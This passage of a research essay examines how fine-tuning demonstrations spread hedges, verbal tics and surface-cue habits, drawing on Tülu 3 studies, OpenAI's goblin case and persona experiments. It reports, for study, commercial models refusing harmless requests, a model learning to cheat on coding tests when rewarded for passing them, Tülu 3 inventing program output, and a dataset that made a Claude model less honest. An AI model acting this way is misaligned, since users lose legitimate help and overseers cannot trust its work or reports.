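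These experiments used one small model, now old, and tuned it for one task at a time. Kang and colleagues also leave open what happens when a model has only partly learned an answer, which is when a hedge helps most.

### Why a demonstration's author can get this wrong

Writers of fine-tuning examples can usually find out whether a question is unsettled, and they can delete a hedge that is only a mannerism, but they can't see whether the model learned the answer in pretraining. Suppose a writer with an encyclopaedia open answers a question about a minor chemist with "She was born in Graz in 1887." The example trains the model to recall the fact if it learned it in pretraining, and otherwise to guess a town and a year and state them as fact. Another writer, unsure about metals, answers "I believe copper melts at about 1,085 °C, but you may want to check." If the model had already learned the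 figure, this example trains it to hedge when it could answer plainly.

Both writers were accurate about their own knowledge, but the model copies their confidence along with their answers. The same demonstration can also have opposite effects on two models, so a set of examples that suits one model may not suit its successor, even if the developer has filtered out guesses.

### A worked example: 1,000 demonstrations, 300 hedged

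In a hypothetical set of 1,000 demonstrations, 300 contain a hedge such as "I think", and the model can already answer 700 of the questions. If the writers ignore which questions the model can answer, about 30 per cent of the demonstrations for those questions will contain a hedge, and so will about 30 per cent of the rest. If the developer tests the model first and matches the hedges to the results, all 300 will fall on questions it can't answer. If the writers instead guess which questions the model will find hard, they might place 200 of the 300 hedges correctly.

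| How the writers placed the hedges | Hedged answers the model knows | Hedged answers it doesn't know | Chance it doesn't know, given a hedge | Chance it doesn't know, given no hedge | Information in the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of what the model knows | 210 | 90 | 30% | 30% | 0 bits |
| By guessing what it knows | 100 | 200 | 67% | 14% | 0.19 bits |
| Matched to what it knows | 0 | 300 | 100% | 0% | 0.88 bits |

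The last column is the mutual information between hedging and knowing. It measures how much a reader's uncertainty about whether the model knows the answer falls, on average, when the reader sees whether the model hedged. Before seeing that, the uncertainty is

$$-0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.7\log_2 0.7 = 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

Matched hedges remove all of the uncertainty. In the middle row, the remaining uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.92 for hedged answers plus 0.7 × 0.59 for plain ones, or 0.69 bits, so the hedge provides only 0.19 bits. This is just over a fifth of the possible information, even though two thirds of the hedges are placed correctly.

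Suppose one model hedges a random 30 per cent of answers and another hedges according to what it knows, at the rates in the table. On the choice of whether to hedge, the second model's loss is 881 bits lower over the 1,000 matched demonstrations, 192 bits lower over the middle set, and no lower over the first set. Training on the first set therefore does not favour connecting hedges with knowledge. In Marty and colleagues' arithmetic, a more complicated rule is favoured only if it reduces the loss by more bits than it takes to describe the rule.

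Suppose each trained model keeps these rates, and users ask 1,000 new questions. Each model knows 900 of the answers and gets the other 100 wrong. A user who checks only the hedged answers would check 300 from the first model and find 30 errors. With the second model, the user would check about 195 answers and find 67 errors. With the third, the user would check 100 answers and find all 100 errors.

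The third model is idealised because it needs a perfect internal signal of which facts it has learned. Real models have at least a partial signal. Without it, the second TriviaQA model in Kang and colleagues' experiment could not have learned to write "I don't know" mainly when new questions were unfamiliar.

### Direct evidence from fine-tuning

There is little direct evidence that hedging spreads from SFT examples, particularly when nobody meant to teach it.

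The nearest thing to the matched case comes from Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They built demonstrations from a model's own answers in four steps:

1. Ask the model each of 5,654 factual questions ten times.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
3. Translate that share into a phrase, using research on how people understand such phrases. For example, "possible" covers confidence from 0.4 to 0.55, and "very likely" from 0.8 to 0.9.
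4. Rewrite the answer with the phrase in it, and fine-tune the model on the result.

Fine-tuning raised the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's score on Yona and colleagues' measure from 0.52 to 0.78. Prompting the model to express uncertainty had raised the score only to 0.58. The fine-tuned model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions, so the hedging carried over to questions from different sources. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

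By itself, 0.78 is not much better than the 0.75 that a constant "maybe" would get. But the hedges in the published sample answers range from "unlikely" to "certain", which suggests the tuned model is doing more than hedging by habit. Some of its answers would still puzzle a user. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the untuned model flatly named Bruce Beresford, while the tuned model said Bryan Elsley was unlikely to be the director. This reflects the tuned model's low confidence in the name, but "I don't know" would have been more helpful.

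Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, came closer to testing a habit. They rewrote some 87,000 responses, about 5 per cent of a large public SFT dataset, to show a chosen trait. One trait was overconfidence (sweeping claims with no sign of doubt), and another was declining to take a position on contested questions. They also planted the trait in about 5 per cent of the data for the next stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The resulting Llama 3.1 8B models showed the planted traits on two collections of prompts. The SFT examples seem to have been necessary, because without them the next stage brought out a trait only under settings that damaged the model's abilities.

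A small share of demonstrations can make a model sound more certain in general. Hedging seems likely to spread in the same way, though this is an inference from the opposite trait.

All these researchers, including Kang and colleagues, deliberately taught caution or confidence. A closer test of incidental hedging would compare two versions of demonstrations written to teach some other rule, differing only in whether the responses contain empty hedges.

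Something like this happened by accident to a reward model, a model that scores responses so that another model can learn from the scores. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), one training set was meant as a control, but its preferred responses happened to be longer and more hedged than the rejected ones. After training, the correlation between the reward model's preferences on separate pairs and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The effect is modest, and a reward model learns from comparisons instead of copying text.

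### Pressures on hedging after the demonstrations

Developers usually train models further after SFT, and this later training can remove hedges the models learned from demonstrations. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions. The models rarely expressed how certain they were unless asked. When asked, they used phrases like "I'm certain" more often than hedges, and 47 per cent of the answers they marked as certain were wrong.

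To find the source of this reluctance, the researchers compared GPT-3 models at three stages of training. The base model and the SFT model hedged more often than they expressed certainty. The third model had also been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the responses, and it expressed certainty more often than it hedged. This suggests that SFT was not the main cause, at least in the GPT-3 family.

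An open reward model showed the same bias. It gave an average score of 4.03 to plain answers, 0.82 to answers marked as certain and −1.86 to hedged ones. In the human preference data used to train it, hedges were slightly more common in rejected responses (5.02 per cent) than in chosen ones (4.47 per cent).

Readers take plain statements as confident, so removing hedges can make them rely more on an answer. In one of Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' experiments, 25 people decided whether to rely on an assistant's answers to hard questions about capital cities. They relied on plain answers nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on answers marked as certain. When the assistant hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90 per cent of the time.

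Language models used as judges can also penalise hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers that people had already checked for correctness, without changing the content. The judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether each answer was correct. The table gives the share of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted.

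| Judge | Plain answers | Hedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo was the exception. In a smaller test, human judges judged 87.3 per cent of plain answers and 87.0 per cent of hedged ones correctly. This result doesn't conflict with the human bias that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found, because marking an answer against a reference is a different task from choosing the better of two responses.

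In another test, Llama 3 70B chose between answers by GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's answers in 58.6 per cent of comparisons, but in only 22.8 per cent after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. There is some reason to mark down "I'm not sure, but the first prime after 50 is 53", since the doubt is unnecessary. But if a judge penalises hedges whether or not they are justified, a developer who uses it to select demonstrations will tend to discard the cautious ones, including those whose caution fits the limits of the model's knowledge.

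Reinforcement learning can reduce hedging even without a biased judge. Kang and colleagues trained models with a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also earned −3, but they declined when declining earned 0.

A less obvious pressure follows from an equation that Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow from evolutionary biology. For a trait visible in the text, the change in its average level $T$ after one training update is

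$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ is how strongly a response shows the trait and $\omega$ is the factor by which the update changed the response's probability. A trait that tends to accompany rewarded responses becomes more common, and one that tends to accompany unrewarded responses becomes rarer, even if the reward takes no account of it. Soubki and colleagues tested this with a small model that earned rewards only for correct arithmetic. The prompts also contained suggested answers. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

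They didn't test hedging, but the equation implies that if a model mostly hedges answers that turn out wrong, as it should, rewarding only correct answers makes hedging rarer. The better its hedges mark errors, the stronger this effect becomes. However, their training method compares several answers to the same question, so hedging would decline under it only if the hedged answers to a question were wrong more often than the plain ones.

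### Whether current models' hedges track confidence

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones, without being asked to express uncertainty. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged answers 40.2 per cent. The hedges therefore carried some information, but only about 0.02 bits by the measure used in the worked example, where the writers' guesses provided ten times as much.

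Some of the questions, such as "When did the king die?" with no king identified, left out a detail needed to answer them. A model has to assume the missing detail to answer such a question, and 52.0 per cent of these answers were wrong. Yet the models hedged these wrong answers only about as often as wrong answers to complete questions. They stated an assumption or pointed out the missing detail before answering in just 27 of 471 answers, though this would have helped the user more than adding "probably".

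Models may use hedges consistently but differently from people. A model might write "perhaps" whenever it is about 80 per cent confident, and a reader who knew this could interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain. For each phrase, they measured the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it by asking the same question repeatedly and looking for contradictions.

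Within one dataset, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with typical errors between 0.08 and 0.16 depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different dataset, the errors grew to between 0.12 and 0.29, with GPT-5's rising from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who learned what "likely" meant in a model's answers about history could therefore be misled by its answers about medicine.

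The phrases also differed little in the confidence they expressed. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their average confidences was between 8 and 29 per cent of the mean. For example, if the mean were 0.7, 20 per cent would be a standard deviation of 0.14, so "possibly" and "very likely" would express similar levels of confidence. Larger models used each phrase more consistently, but their phrases did not differ more in confidence.

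Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings was 0.88. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, and without it the correlation fell to 0.27. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.86 to 0.39, though for one small Qwen model it hardly changed. So in most models, whether the model hedged at all was more consistent than which phrase it chose. Liu and Cohan focused on models trained with human feedback and left open whether models trained only on demonstrations would use the phrases differently.

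## Where learned habits appear outside the cases they were taught on

The scope of a habit that a model learns from demonstrations, such as a closing hedge or a fixed length, is the range of prompts on which the model shows it. The developer who wrote the 200 pieces of advice wanted the model to raise an objection whenever someone asks for advice, but users don't want one when they ask a factual question, such as what time zone Lisbon is in.

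A model can misapply a learned habit by showing it everywhere or by showing it in response to a surface cue, a feature of the prompt's wording or layout that triggers the habit whether or not the intended rule applies. Suppose all 200 requests happened to begin with "Should I". A model that had tied its objections to those words would object to "Should I see two lines if the test is positive?" but not to "I've been offered a job in Leeds and can't decide."

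| Scope the model learned | Advice, "Should I" | Advice, other wording | Not advice, "Should I" | Not advice, other wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | Objects | Objects | Doesn't object | Doesn't object |
| Everywhere | Objects | Objects | Objects | Objects |
| Surface cue | Objects | Doesn't object | Objects | Doesn't object |

The demonstrations cover only the first column. If the developer tests the model on new requests for advice that also begin with "Should I", all three versions will pass.

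Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measure one part of scope. They train a habit under one system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and then test the model under others. Their measure of narrowness is

$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B_i$$

where $B_{\text{train}}$ is how often the habit appears under the training prompt and $B_i$ is how often it appears under each of $n$ other prompts. A habit that shows up in 60 per cent of responses under its own prompt and 5 per cent elsewhere has a narrowness of 55 points. A value near zero means that the habit appears everywhere, or that the model hardly learned it at all, so the rates themselves matter too. The measure says nothing about surface cues in the user's own message.

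Whether a habit is out of place depends on the response it appears in, so counting alone can't show it. "Let me know if you have questions" may suit the end of a tax explanation but not a one-word translation. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and proposes reporting the share of responses in which a phrase appears and a reader judges it unnecessary.

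In an experiment in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a style spread more widely than the behaviour it came with. The researchers fine-tuned models on risky advice and tried to confine its effects to prompts containing an invented marker word. Misaligned answers rose sharply when the word was in the system prompt, but the style of the training examples was already common without the word and became only slightly more common with it.

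### Surface cues in Tülu 3

Researchers need the training data to trace a surface cue to its source, but most companies keep that data private. Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers, at the research institute Ai2, published all the data they trained it on. Its roughly 940,000 demonstrations come from many datasets, each assembled for its own purpose. If a wording is common in one dataset and rare in the others, a model can learn to respond to that wording with whatever the dataset teaches. The researchers used one program to search for misplaced behaviour and another to find the training examples most likely to have caused it.

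Formal words like "elucidate" sometimes led Tülu 3 to answer questions about language with code. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 per cent of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The researchers also searched descriptions of the training responses for "provides extensive code examples". Of the 1,000 closest matches, 831 belonged to examples with formal, elaborate prompts.

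The figure of 831 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how many of the examples with code had formal wording. Whether the model learns to respond to formal wording with code depends instead on how many of the formally worded examples had code. The count for "elucidate" measures this, at least for that word. The researchers did not retrain the model without these prompts, so the cause is likely but not proved.

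A model can pick up a habit that spreads this way from very few examples. Tülu 3's data included 220 prompts teaching the model who made it, or about 1 in 4,300 demonstrations. The trained model sometimes named Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models too, including Anthropic's Claude. A likely reason is that the 220 examples fit both "Ai2 made me" and "Ai2 makes AI models", and there was little else in the data to distinguish the two. Lack of information is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Anthropic announced Claude in March 2023 and the training text for Llama 3.1, which Tülu 3 was built on, runs to December of that year.

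A few of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples showed the assistant declining to give technical details of the iPhone 13, apparently to teach the model not to disclose confidential information. The model then refused a range of harmless questions about the phone, which had been on sale since 2021.

Two of the cues affected test scores. One came from data-extraction tasks, whose prompts have section labels like "Context:", use phrases like "You will be shown", and often ask for just yes or no. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions in this layout, without asking for any particular form of answer. Tülu 3 used 70 per cent fewer tokens on average, often giving a single word instead of showing its working, and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent.

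To test whether the rewritten questions were simply harder to read, the researchers gave both versions to Qwen2-7B, which had not gone through Tülu 3's training. Its answers hardly changed in length or accuracy, so Tülu 3's training data is the best explanation, though the two models differ in other ways as well. Tülu 3's accuracy probably fell because a model that stops after one word has no chance to work through the problem.

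The other cue was LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting formulas. One mathematics dataset accounts for 6.8 per cent of the demonstrations. LaTeX appears in 23 per cent of its prompts, against 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics data, and 65 per cent of its responses use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these responses it writes the code and then makes up the output.

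The researchers added LaTeX markup to questions from another mathematics collection, for example by putting dollar signs around the numbers, without changing the problems. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by half, and its accuracy fell because the outputs it made up were often wrong.

Other habits did less harm. Tülu 3 learned from short training answers in Malay and Indonesian to let the length of its answers depend partly on the language of the question. When asked in English how many planets the solar system has, it named all eight and added a note about Pluto, but when asked in Malay, it replied in one sentence that there are eight. It also dropped its usual "Sure, here is the code" when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function".

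Some examples had no sensible purpose. In one, a parent wanted to encourage a child to read, and the answer was a short story called "Alex's Literary Adventure". From many examples like this, Tülu 3 learned to answer some simple questions with fiction about 8 per cent of the time. A careful reader would catch such examples one by one but would miss the problem with "elucidate", because each coding prompt that uses the word is reasonable on its own.

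### Rejecting true inventions

The best causal evidence concerns about 250 demonstrations that corrected a false belief, part of a set of about 11,000 meant to make Tülu 3 more willing to challenge a user's mistaken assumptions. A typical prompt asks when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the response says that he didn't. The trained model also gave this kind of answer to questions of the same form when the person really had invented the thing, saying, for instance, that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod.

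All 250 responses fit two policies equally well. One is to reject the premise if it is false, and the other is to reject it whenever someone asks "When did *person* invent *thing*?" To find out how the examples produced the second, Murray and colleagues trained a series of models and varied two quantities:

1. The number of examples in which the response rejects a false invention.
2. The number of examples in which the response accepts a true invention and answers the question.

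They then asked each model about true inventions and counted how many it rejected. Removing examples of the first kind reduced these mistaken rejections, as did adding examples of the second kind. Every model still rejected over 90 per cent of false inventions, so neither remedy weakened the intended behaviour much. This also casts some doubt on how much the rejection examples were needed, since models trained on fewer of them passed the same test.

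The two remedies probably work for different reasons. Suppose a model considers only the form of the question, and the data contain $n$ rejections and $m$ acceptances in that form. The SFT loss is then lowest if the model rejects with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

With 250 rejections and no acceptances, a model can predict every response with probability 1 from the form of the question alone. With 250 of each, that probability falls to one half, and a model relying on the form loses one bit on every example, or 500 bits in total. A model that checks whether the person really invented the thing avoids that loss, so training now favours checking. Cutting the rejections to 25 without adding acceptances would leave the form of the question a perfect predictor, but training would push the model towards it much less.

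In a second set of runs, the researchers again varied the number of invention rejections, with and without the rest of the 11,000 examples. Models trained without the rest rejected true inventions less often overall. Examples about doubtful medical claims, for instance, can therefore make a model more likely to contradict someone about lightning rods, and a developer who inspected only the 250 would miss part of the cause.

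*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tests how the frequency of a misleading pattern in the training data affects a model. It compares training sets in which the pattern held for 10 per cent or 90 per cent of examples, using tasks in mathematics, constrained instructions and questions about documents. The models were trained on either demonstrations or preferences. They often did worse when the pattern was more frequent, but not always. A frequent pattern is therefore worth checking, though its frequency doesn't reliably predict what the model will do.

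### A traced catchphrase

A model could work out how to respond to the invention questions by checking a fact, but Tülu 3 also had a habit that involved no fact to check. When a mathematics problem came in two parts, labelled "1." and "2." or "Role A" and "Role B", it tended to end its solution with "I hope it is correct." The phrase made no difference to the model's accuracy, so the habit can be studied separately from accuracy.

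More than 100,000 of the demonstrations, over a tenth of the total, share this pattern. When a prompt had the two numbered parts, 93 per cent of responses contained the phrase. Murray and colleagues trained models on mixtures of this data and the same data with the phrase deleted, varying the amount of each. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never used it, so it did not come from pretraining. The other models used it more often when trained on more examples containing it, and less often when trained on more examples without it.

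The models had learned roughly how often such answers should end that way, much as Kang and colleagues' models learned how often to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". If a developer deleted the phrase from half the examples, a model trained on them would therefore probably still use it quite often.

A user who took "I hope it is correct" as a sign of doubt would double-check the two-part problems and trust the others without good reason.

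### Later training and larger models

Later training doesn't reliably remove accidental habits like these. Ai2 trained Tülu 3 first with supervised fine-tuning, then with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and finally with reinforcement learning. It released the version from each stage, so Murray and colleagues could track several habits across all three. For each habit, they measured how much more often it appeared when they added its cue to a prompt.

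Some habits grew stronger in the later stages and some grew weaker, but they generally did not disappear. The researchers found no simple way to predict which habits would strengthen and which would weaken. They could follow only a handful of habits in one family of models, and their experiments with altered data did not include the later stages.

The most surprising habit to persist was inventing sympy output, because it made the model's answers wrong and the final stage of training included rewards for correct answers in mathematics. One possible reason is that invented output is often correct when the algebra is easy. Another is that the rewarded problems seldom contained the markup that triggered the habit, so the rewards had little effect on it. Nobody has tested either explanation.

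Ai2 trained versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same demonstrations. All three clearly showed the accidental habits, though the smallest followed them most consistently.

### Misplaced habits in commercial models

Murray and colleagues also ran their search on commercial models from late 2025, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. One user gave GPT-5.1 a list of suggestions beginning "If it's sunny, go for a walk", and it replied with a Python program, perhaps because of the repeated "if". A parent told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room while his friend cried, and the model treated the message as a riddle.

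For each model, the researchers searched separately for five kinds of misplaced behaviour and kept the 75 prompts and responses that scored worst. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 refused harmless requests in all 75 of those kept, Gemini 3 in 13 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 1 per cent. Unneeded mathematics was rarer, appearing in 0 to 24 per cent of those kept for the commercial models.

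These scores come from searches for failures, so they don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. A search typically tried tens of thousands of prompts, concentrating on the kinds that had already caused failures, and kept only the worst. A score of 100 per cent means that the search found at least 75 failures, but the model may still behave properly on almost everything people ask it.

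However, the failures mostly persisted when the prompts were reworded. The researchers took the 45 worst prompts from each search, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 responses to every version. Except in mathematics, the models generally still failed tens of per cent of the time.

The oddest case is Claude Haiku 4.5's response to simple sums. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The researchers tried many wordings of a similar question, 20 times each:

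| Question to Claude Haiku 4.5 | Answered "No" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7? Please confirm. | 95% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Could 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |

The model had the right sum, since it repeated the sum while denying it. Something in the wording triggered the denial, but the researchers found no pattern that separated the first rows from the last. The denials resemble Tülu 3's denials of true inventions, which suggests a similar cause, but this can't be confirmed without Anthropic's training data.

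Extra text before the question weakened these habits. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the Claude models' failure rates. Tülu 3 rejected fewer true inventions when the researchers placed other exchanges before the question, even when those exchanges were themselves rejections of false inventions. The researchers suggest that the model had learned its habit from short, standalone questions, so a longer conversation no longer looked like the training examples. If they are right, the absence of context was part of what triggered the habit, and tests that use single bare questions will produce more of these failures than users of a finished product would see.

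### OpenAI's goblins

A habit can also pass from one generation of a company's models to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes one case in unusual detail. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in the model's metaphors and asked for them to be included in the investigation. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before the launch, and it did not find the increases alarming at the time.

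The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated in responses from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose at the time. Its system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

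The prompt explains part of that. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses containing those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined. Nobody had meant to reward goblins, but they happened to accompany the playful writing that the reward was meant to encourage, and Soubki and colleagues' equation predicts that such a trait will spread.

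OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. A habit can spread this way and still be much more common in the cases where it was rewarded. If creatures appeared in 100 of every 10,000 responses with the prompt and 2 of every 10,000 without it, and both rates tripled, the new figures would be 300 and 6.

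"Nearly the same proportion" describes OpenAI's training samples, but growth in live use was far less even. According to OpenAI's chart in PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, mentions of goblins under the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881 per cent between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose by 265 per cent under Friendly and fell under Efficient and Professional. The two findings are compatible, because people who choose different personalities probably ask about different things, and an instruction to be efficient leaves little room for metaphors.

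After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 used creature words such as "goblin" less often. GPT-5.5 launched without that personality but used these words more than GPT-5.4 had. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward made playful responses more common, some of those responses mentioned goblins, and OpenAI then reused model-written responses as demonstrations. Training on them made goblin mentions even more likely. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention such creatures unless they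 were clearly relevant.

### What the reward explains and what the recycled examples explain

The reward explains the growth in creature words under the Nerdy prompt well, since OpenAI measured directly that it gave higher scores to responses containing them. It may also explain the growth without the prompt, because the words became more common both with and without it over the same period of training. Recycled examples aren't needed to explain either increase, although OpenAI doesn't say whether the demonstrations for GPT-5.4 already included earlier models' responses.

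The recycled examples matter most for GPT-5.5. Once a response written under the Nerdy prompt is reused as an ordinary training example, nothing marks the goblin as part of that personality. If the developer also drops the original system prompt, the example directly trains the model to talk about goblins when it has no special instructions.

GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it could still have been trained with the Nerdy reward, because its training began before OpenAI discovered the problem. OpenAI doesn't say how many creature examples there were, and doesn't report training a model with the examples but without the reward. It also removed the two together, so if the goblins have gone from later models, it will be unclear which change worked.

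Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested part of this in October 2026 by recreating the habit in small open models, using demonstrations alone. They gave a model the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include a goblin, had it answer prompts from Tülu 3's data, and kept only the answers that included one. When asked for the time in Perth, for example, the model included some ancient wisdom of the goblins. They then fine-tuned models on these answers, either with no system prompt or with one describing a character, and counted goblin mentions in the models' answers to new questions.

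| Fine-tuning on goblin answers | Mentions under the character's prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under a character's prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under a character's prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Recycled answers can therefore spread the habit widely without any reward if the developer trains on them without the character's prompt. Keeping that prompt confined the habit almost completely, but a bland system prompt did not. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same answers under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins 60.1 per cent of the time under that prompt and 50.5 per cent under others.

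The third row shows why the order of training matters. Training under a character's prompt normally did not affect behaviour under other prompts, but in a model that already had the habit, it raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 per cent. A company that reuses such responses for training and then keeps rewarding the personality could get a similar effect.

To explain these results, the researchers propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that keeps the model close to its default changes this shared persona, while training under a more distinctive prompt mostly changes how the model behaves in that role. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four habits, the further the training prompt moved the model's internal state from its default, the more confined the habit stayed. The correlation averaged 0.72 for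 one model and 0.59 for the other.

In the second row, goblins stayed almost entirely within the prompt used in training, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that they spread from the Nerdy prompt during training. Reinforcement learning may behave differently. In another of the experiments, a model rewarded for passing coding tests under a programmer's prompt learned to cheat in 49.8 per cent of its answers, and it cheated in 41.8 per cent with no system prompt. But a programmer's prompt is probably closer to the default than a goblin-loving mentor's, and cheating is a different kind of habit from using a figure of speech. The demonstrations were also much more concentrated than OpenAI's could have been, because every one of them contained a goblin. The experiment shows that recycled examples are enough to cause the spread, but not that they caused it in GPT-5.5.

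As of 1 October 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues had found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models. Much of what they did find was individual users' impressions, with some users complaining of stock phrases and others praising clearer prose.

### Predicting the spread from the data

OpenAI traced its goblins only after people had noticed them in use. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious surprise at Anthropic. After releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that a dataset for teaching business skills had made the model less honest, and it used that finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

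Ye and colleagues tested whether people can foresee such effects by reading the examples. They built thousands of small datasets, most of about 150 demonstrations, that read like ordinary training data but changed a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. In 63 per cent of trials, machine-learning researchers shown a selection of 64 picked out a behaviour that the dataset caused, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A leading language model scored 86 per cent on the same datasets.

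The researchers had searched for datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so people would probably predict the effects of ordinary datasets more accurately. Many of the coincidences in Tülu 3's data are also much simpler. Anyone could find the one involving "elucidate" by counting where the word appears, but they would first have to think of checking that word.

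## Whether the rule generalizes as far as the style

People noticed GPT-5.5's goblins and Tülu 3's refusals to discuss the iPhone because they were out of place. A rule's failure to spread is much harder to notice, since a sensible answer that is missing an objection doesn't look like a mistake. A list of habits that turned up in the wrong places therefore can't show that style spreads further than the rules it comes with. Showing that requires measuring how far both spread after the same training.

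### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the 200 invented pieces of advice are all about money and work, but the developer wants the model to object to advice on any subject. The test then needs requests for advice on other subjects, such as gardens, pets and travel. It also needs separate scores for the rule and the style, because a judge who gives each answer one overall mark may mistake a closing hedge for an objection. A program can count the hedges and bullets, then cut the opening praise and closing hedge before a judge looks for an objection.

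The developer should run the same test before training, since an assistant that already used bullets in most of its advice didn't learn them from the examples. The transfer ratio then compares the gain on new domains with the gain on the trained ones:

$$T = \frac{A_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{trained}} - B_{\text{trained}}}$$

Here $A$ is how often a feature appears after training and $B$ is how often it appeared before. A ratio of 1 means that the feature gained as much on new domains as on trained ones, and 0 means that it gained nothing there. With invented numbers for the 200 examples:

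| Feature | Money and work, before and after | Other advice, before and after | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the strongest objection | 20%, 80% | 25%, 49% | 24/60 = 0.40 |
| Ends with a hedge | 15%, 95% | 10%, 74% | 64/80 = 0.80 |
| Uses bullets | 70%, 100% | 60%, 84% | 24/30 = 0.80 |

Bullets have the same transfer ratio as the closing hedge. Their rate after training was the highest, at 84 per cent, but the model already used them in 60 per cent of its other advice before training.

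The ratios are imprecise because each rate comes from 100 prompts. The margin of error is about 0.23 either way for the rule and 0.15 for the hedge. The data are enough to conclude that the hedge spread further, but not to estimate how much further. The ratio is almost meaningless for a feature that gained only a few points on the trained domains.

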